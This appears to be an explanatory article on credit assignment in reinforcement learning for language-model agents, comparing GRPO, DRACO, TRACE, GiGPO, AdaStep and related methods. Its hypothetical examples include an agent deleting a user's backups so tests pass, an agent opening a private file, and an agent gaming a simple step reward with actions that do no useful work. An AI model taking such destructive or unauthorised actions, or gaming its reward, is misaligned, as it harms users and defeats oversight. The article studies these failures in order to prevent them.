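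The training method uses these marks to reward the language model after every segment, such as a sentence, so a false sentence can lower the reward where it occurs. It also uses separate reward models for factual errors, irrelevance and missing information. In a preferred answer with one false sentence, the factual model can penalise that sentence while the others reward the rest. Wu et al. tested the method on reducing toxic language and on answering questions at length. Performance improved in both automatic and human evaluations, and different mixtures of the reward models produced different styles of answer.

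Separate reward models also help with omissions, which have no location in the text. Annotators can't highlight a missing fact, just as they can't point to the moment in a robot's run that corresponds to "did not hit a human". A model that scores completeness can still lower the reward, but it can't trace the omission to a particular token, because the same sentence would have been fine if the next one had supplied the missing fact.

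Separating errors by type requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an error and how much weight each type should get. Comparing whole responses requires neither decision, and it can capture qualities that no one thought to list, such as tone or the order of ideas. An engineer could therefore use error marks for faults that people can point to and comparisons for qualities of the whole response.

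## Agents trained on the result of a long task

A language model that works as an agent acts many times before anyone judges the result. It might search a website, read a file, run a program and edit some code, and it sees what each action did before it chooses the next. One action and its output make up a *turn*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts the solution to a school mathematics problem at 200–800 tokens in a single turn. A run on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair software, takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. The developer often has one result for the whole run, such as whether the repaired program passes its tests.

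### One score for every token

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a common way to train on such results. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run i gets a score Rᵢ. The advantage of the run is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training weights the log-probability of every token the agent wrote in run i by Aᵢ, so it makes all of those tokens more likely if the run was above average and less likely if it was below.

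Suppose an agent must repair a program on a computer whose disk is full, and the tests need free space. A run scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If one run in four succeeds, the scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

| Run | What the agent does | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the fault, deletes the user's backups to free space, repairs the fault | 1 | +1.73 |
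| 2 | finds the fault, makes a wrong repair | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | edits the wrong file | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | edits the wrong file | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on the result of a long task gives every step in a run the same credit or blame. It therefore rewards deleting the backups as much as repairing the fault in run 1, and penalizes finding the fault as much as making the wrong repair in run 2.

In GRPO, the test supplies the reward, so no person has to compare the runs and no reward model has to be fitted to the comparisons. This leaves the ordinary credit-assignment problem of reinforcement learning, in which an agent can correct some errors by trying again. Suppose the agent sometimes rereads a file for no reason, and a quarter of runs succeed whether or not it does. A successful run then has an advantage of about 1.73 and a failed run about −0.58, so the average advantage of rereading is 0.25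 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58, which is zero up to rounding. Rereading may be rewarded in any one group of runs, but the errors cancel over many groups.

The errors don't cancel for deleting the backups, because the deletion frees space that the tests need. On average, training makes the deletion more likely, however many runs the agent makes. If another run succeeded after clearing only temporary files, both runs would score 1. A person comparing the two could prefer the run that kept the backups, so in this respect the test provides less information than a comparison.

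### Where step credit can come from

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 propose a method that directly assigns credit. Of those 56, 31 deal at least partly with agents, 21 with reasoning and 4 with teams of agents. Some methods restart a run from an intermediate point many times and average the results. Others train a second network, a *critic*, to predict the final result. Some ask a language model to judge each turn, and others estimate what would have happened without that turn.

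Restarting the agent from the same situation gives the most direct evidence about an action, because it shows what happens when the agent does something else. But the agent can't always return to the same situation. A web page may have changed since the first attempt, and an agent can't unsend an email. Zhang therefore treats critics' and judges' scores as proxies until somebody checks them against restarts or similar evidence.

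*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses restarts for training. The agent diagnoses its own run, identifies the turn where it went wrong and tries again from there with written advice. Training leaves out the advice and ignores the turns before the restart, because both attempts share them. This resembles Step-DPO, which compares two solutions only from the first error onwards. On agent and mathematics tasks, the method achieved relative improvements of 5% to 52% over its baselines. It depends on the agent's diagnosis, because if the agent restarts after the real mistake, the mistake stays in the shared turns that training ignores.

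### Criteria that point to particular steps

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains agents without any test results. For each task, a judge (GPT-5.4) reads the instruction and the group's runs and writes a list of criteria. One task was to follow every artist with an indie song in the user's playlists, and its criteria included using only the user's own playlists. The method keeps only the criteria that at least one run failed. The judge marks each run on each criterion and cites the steps that decided the verdict. A run with p passes and f fails scores (p − f) / (p + f), and GRPO turns the scores into advantages.

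DRACO then divides each run's advantage among its steps. The quality Q of a step is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it, and an uncited step gets the average quality of the cited ones. The weight of a step is

- Q, if the run's advantage is positive or zero
- 1 − Q, if the run's advantage is negative.

A step's share of the total push is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The share doesn't depend on the step's length, so the agent can't gain credit by making a step longer.

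In the repair example, suppose the criteria are finding the fault, repairing it and leaving the user's files alone. Runs 1 and 2 each pass two of the three, and runs 3 and 4 each pass one, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In run 1, the deletion has a quality of 0 and gets no credit, so finding and repairing the fault share all the credit.

The deletion isn't penalized either, because a step's advantage never has the opposite sign from its run's. It can be penalized later, as the agent improves. If runs 3 and 4 later repair the fault and keep the backups, every run finds the fault, so that criterion no longer counts. Run 1 then scores 0 against a group average of 0.5 and has an advantage of −1. If its three steps are finding the fault, deleting the backups and repairing the fault, the deletion gets two thirds of the blame and the repair gets none.

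Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on 90 tasks from AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They tested it on new AppWorld tasks, on a harder set with unfamiliar apps, and on customer service for a bank.

| Training | AppWorld | AppWorld, harder set | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| GRPO on test results | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
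| Fixed criteria | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed criteria and step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| New criteria for each task | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| New criteria and step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

On the main AppWorld test, step credit raised the score by 3.2 points with task-specific criteria but only 0.8 with fixed ones. The agent soon passed almost all the fixed criteria, and when a run passes every criterion, all its steps get equal credit. As a result, step credit could not distinguish between steps in 76% of runs with fixed criteria, compared with 48% with DRACO.

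The explanation fits the mechanism, but the differences supporting it are small. The tests were repeated on the same trained agents, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. Training on random rewards reached 74.0%, so some of the gain over the untrained model requires no information about the task. The evidence for a step's quality is also thin, since the median step was cited by one criterion. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that a better final score doesn't show that credit was assigned to the right steps.

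### Progress towards a known answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train agents to answer research questions by searching through documents. The developer knows the right answer during training, so the method can measure whether each turn made that answer easier to predict. A frozen copy of the original model reads the run so far and gives a probability to each token of the right answer. Let ℓ be the average logarithm of these probabilities, and call 0.1 − ℓ the *gap*. The credit for a turn is

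log(gap before the turn / gap after the turn).

Halving the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A run might go like this:

| Turn | Gap afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4.0 | – |
| searches | 4.0 | 0 |
| opens a relevant document | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| opens a misleading page | 2.5 | −0.22 |
| finds the decisive sentence | 0.5 | +1.61 |

The credits add up to 2.08, which is log(4.0 / 0.5). The total depends only on where the run starts and ends, so extra turns that change nothing can't increase it.

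The search gets no credit in the table, although it found the relevant document. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. This raises the search's credit to 0.17. Using too long a window of later turns hurts performance, because a turn then gets credit for later successes that had little to do with it. In the tests, the longest window scored below plain GRPO.

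The final advantage of an ordinary turn is the run's GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times the turn credit. The last few turns also get an extra share of the outcome. With these weights, training usually still lowers the probability of a good turn in a failed run. If the run's advantage is −0.58, the turn credit would have to exceed 2.9 to outweigh it. The turn credit matters most when every run in a group fails, because the GRPO advantages are then all zero.

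BrowseComp-Plus is a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The table gives accuracy for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. GSPO changes how GRPO weights its updates, and GiGPO also assigns credit to individual steps by comparing visits to the same state.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 36.4% |
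| GSPO | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | 27.7% | 33.0% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% |

TRACE also beat the other training methods on three benchmarks that use the open web. When Tao and colleagues credited the plain change in ℓ instead of the logarithm of the ratio, the smaller model scored 32.4% rather than 35.5%. They warn that they trained each variant only once.

The method needs a short answer that the developer knows in advance, so it does not suit tasks with many correct outputs, such as repairing a program or replying politely to a customer. An increase in the answer's predictability is also only a proxy for progress, because a page that mentions the answer by chance may receive as much reward as one that supports it.

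### Several visits to the same state

GiGPO compares each step with steps from other runs in the group, so it doesn't need a right answer. Different runs often pass through the same state, such as the same page of an online shop. For each visit, GiGPO discounts the final result by the number of steps taken to reach it, then compares it with the average for all visits to that state. It adds the difference, called the local advantage, to the run's GRPO advantage.

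The local advantage is noisy because it depends on everything the agent did afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a shopping task. In two runs, the agent clicked on the flavour the customer had asked for and made the right purchase. One run took 8 steps, and the other took 23 because the agent went back to the search results. GiGPO gave the same correct click +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one.

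AdaStep multiplies the local advantage by a weight for each state. The variation in results after a state has two parts: the differences between the average results of the actions, and the differences between runs that took the same action. The weight is

w = variance between actions / (variance between actions + average variance within an action).

Suppose one action led to results of 0.9 and 0.7, and another to 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the variance between actions is 0.09. The variance within each action is 0.01, which gives a weight of 0.9. If the results had been 0.9 and 0.1 for one action and 0.7 and 0.1 for the other, the weight would be about 0.02. The action hardly mattered in the second case, so the agent should learn little from the differences. Wang and colleagues prove that this weight minimises the expected squared error of the local estimate if the visits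 are independent and the variances are known.

In the shopping example, the two clicks got +1.07 and +0.35 after the correction. Another task was to put a cooled pot on a stove, and in one group the agent washed the pot four times, which doesn't cool it. One of the four runs succeeded anyway. GiGPO gave the washing in that run +4.13, and AdaStep reduced this to +0.86, so the useless step still got credit because the run succeeded.

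AdaStep can calculate the weight only if at least two actions occurred in the state and each occurred at least twice. Otherwise, it sets the weight to 1 and uses only the local estimate. The theory gives no reason to expect this default to work best, but it did on the shopping task, where success was 82.4% with a default of 1 and 80.1% with a default of 0.

The tests used ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks, WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter model and three training runs per method, the results on the first two were:

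| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.5% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 92.7% | 77.6% |
| HGPO (a refinement of GiGPO) | 94.8% | 78.5% |
| AdaStep | 97.7% | 82.4% |

On ScienceWorld, AdaStep beat GiGPO by only half a point with this model but by nine points with a smaller one. Wang and colleagues also checked how accurate the credit was, which few of these studies do. For 3,666 states in WebShop, they estimated the advantage of each action from runs they had set aside. AdaStep's credit was closer to these estimates than the credit from GiGPO or from a fixed weight of 0.5.

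### Asking a model about each step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a commercial model, Jev 1.13, that answers yes/no questions with a probability. It reads the log of a run, including whether the run succeeded, and estimates for each step whether it made progress towards completing the task. If p is the answer for a step, its credit is

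c = (p − average p in the group) / (standard deviation of p in the group),

with a lower limit of 0.1 on the standard deviation. The step's final advantage is its GRPO advantage plus a constant times c.

This gives the agent something to learn from even when every run fails. At the start of training, all the runs failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop. Using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Fan and colleagues added the step credit to GRPO, to GiGPO and to GraphGPO, which derives step credit from a graph of visited states. Each cell gives the success rate without and with it:

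| Method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% / 90.0% | 63.7% / 92.9% | 59.1% / 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% / 91.3% | 86.6% / 93.5% | 66.1% / 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% / 94.0% | 88.3% / 93.6% | 73.8% / 75.9% |

A control experiment shows that step credit doesn't always help. A simple rule gave 0 to steps that were invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step, and 1 to all others. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which earned a 1 without helping it complete the task. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 11% of the familiar rooms, compared with 37% for plain GRPO and 72% with the decision model.

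Accurate scores for individual steps can also train an agent badly. On WebShop, an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so purchases score lower than searches. Suppose purchases average 0.2 and searches average 0.6, in a group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A typical purchase then gets a normalized score of −1.2 and a typical search gets +0.4. An agent trained this way searched more and bought less, although it can't succeed without buying. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

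The title is too broad, because the two benchmarks have fairly short tasks in which progress is easy to recognise from a text log. Fan and colleagues also note that the added credit can change which behaviour training favours in the end, so a mistaken judge could steer the agent away from the task.

### Work that people accept later

Outside benchmarks, there may be no test to run. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its data from people using coding agents for their own work. The researchers divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent reported that it had finished.

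The result arrives later, if at all. Programmers submit changes to a project as a *pull request*, which the maintainers may accept, or *merge*. One pull request can contain work from several segments, as well as work by people. Labelling segments by whether the request was merged gives them all the same label, much as GRPO gives every token the same advantage. The researchers therefore also calculated *code survival*, the share of a segment's lines that remain in the final merged version. If 90 of the 100 lines written in one segment survive, and none of the 50 written in another do, both segments count as merged, but their survival scores are 0.9 and 0.

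Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% had a survival score. To use the rest, the researchers had a language model label every segment for 24 features, such as skipped tests, a frustrated reply from the user or a risky action without permission. They then trained a small critic to predict both the features and the outcome.

When success was judged by code survival, the best critic ranked a successful segment above an unsuccessful one 69% of the time. Critics trained only on benchmark data did slightly worse than chance on real work. The critic was more useful for choosing among attempts. On 148 SWE-bench tasks where some of eight attempts succeeded and some failed, it picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 63.6% for a critic trained without the 24 features.

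The segments the critic scored highest helped less as training data. Training on them raised a model's solve rate on SWE-bench from 46.6% to 47.8%, a gain of six tasks out of 500. Training instead on segments whose code had all survived raised it to 50.4%.

### What records of real work show about cause

In benchmark runs, agents succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often when they tested too little or left the work incomplete. The links were weaker in real use. These behaviours may not cause the failures, since a hard task could lead to both poor testing and failure. Code was 13 points less likely to survive when a user asked to undo a change, but that request is a reaction to the work and may itself be why the code was removed.

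Code survival has similar problems. Users can keep bad code because nobody noticed it, or delete good code because they changed their minds. The score also covers a whole segment, so dozens of actions still share one value.

More records won't necessarily help if they omit something that affected both the action and the result. Zhang proves this with a small example, adapted here to a server. Suppose an agent restarts a server exactly when it is overloaded, the server is overloaded half the time, and every run succeeds. The logs show the restarts and the successes but not the overload. Restarting may have been essential when the server was overloaded and harmless otherwise, which gives it an average effect of +½ on success. Or it may have been unnecessary when the server was overloaded and would have ruined the other runs, which gives −½. Both accounts fit the logs, so no analysis of the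 logs alone can determine whether restarting helps or harms on average.

An experimenter could settle the question by restoring the same server state and running the task with and without the restart. Real users rarely allow this because they don't want an agent to repeat a day's work with one action changed. A developer can run both versions in a copy of the project, but the copy doesn't include the user's reactions.

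### An unwanted action that helps

Even perfectly accurate credit assignment would reward the agent for deleting the user's backups, because the deletion made room for the tests and so contributed to success. AdaStep and GiGPO estimate each step's contribution from results, so better estimates would reward the deletion more reliably. TRACE has the same weakness in research tasks. If an agent opens a private file containing the answer, the answer becomes much easier to predict, so that turn earns a large credit.

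The objection has to be added to the training signal separately. For example, a decision model could also estimate the probability that each step left the user's files unharmed. Suppose the four runs contain 40 steps, and the deletion gets a probability of 0 while the rest get 1. The mean is then 0.975 and the standard deviation 0.156, so the deletion's credit is −6.2. Adding this to its GRPO advantage of +1.73 gives about −4.5, which would make the deletion less likely even though the run succeeded. Fan and colleagues asked only about progress, so this use is untested.

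DRACO can express the objection as a criterion, but it can't make the deletion's advantage negative while the run scores above its group's average. Some evidence suggests that criteria can discourage unwanted actions. Untrained agents failed the criterion "Protects secret values" in 82% of the runs used to write the fixed list. Early in training, its pass rate was among those that rose the most, and step credit made a clearer difference on this criterion than on any other. However, the same judge supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, so an independent check would be more convincing.

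The critic for coding agents learns to recognise risky actions taken without permission, but its success score predicts whether code survives. A risky action therefore lowers that score only to the extent that such actions correlate with discarded code. A developer who wants to discourage them would have to penalise the critic's predicted risk separately, or have a person highlight the action. Both options depend on someone anticipating the harm or noticing it in the log.
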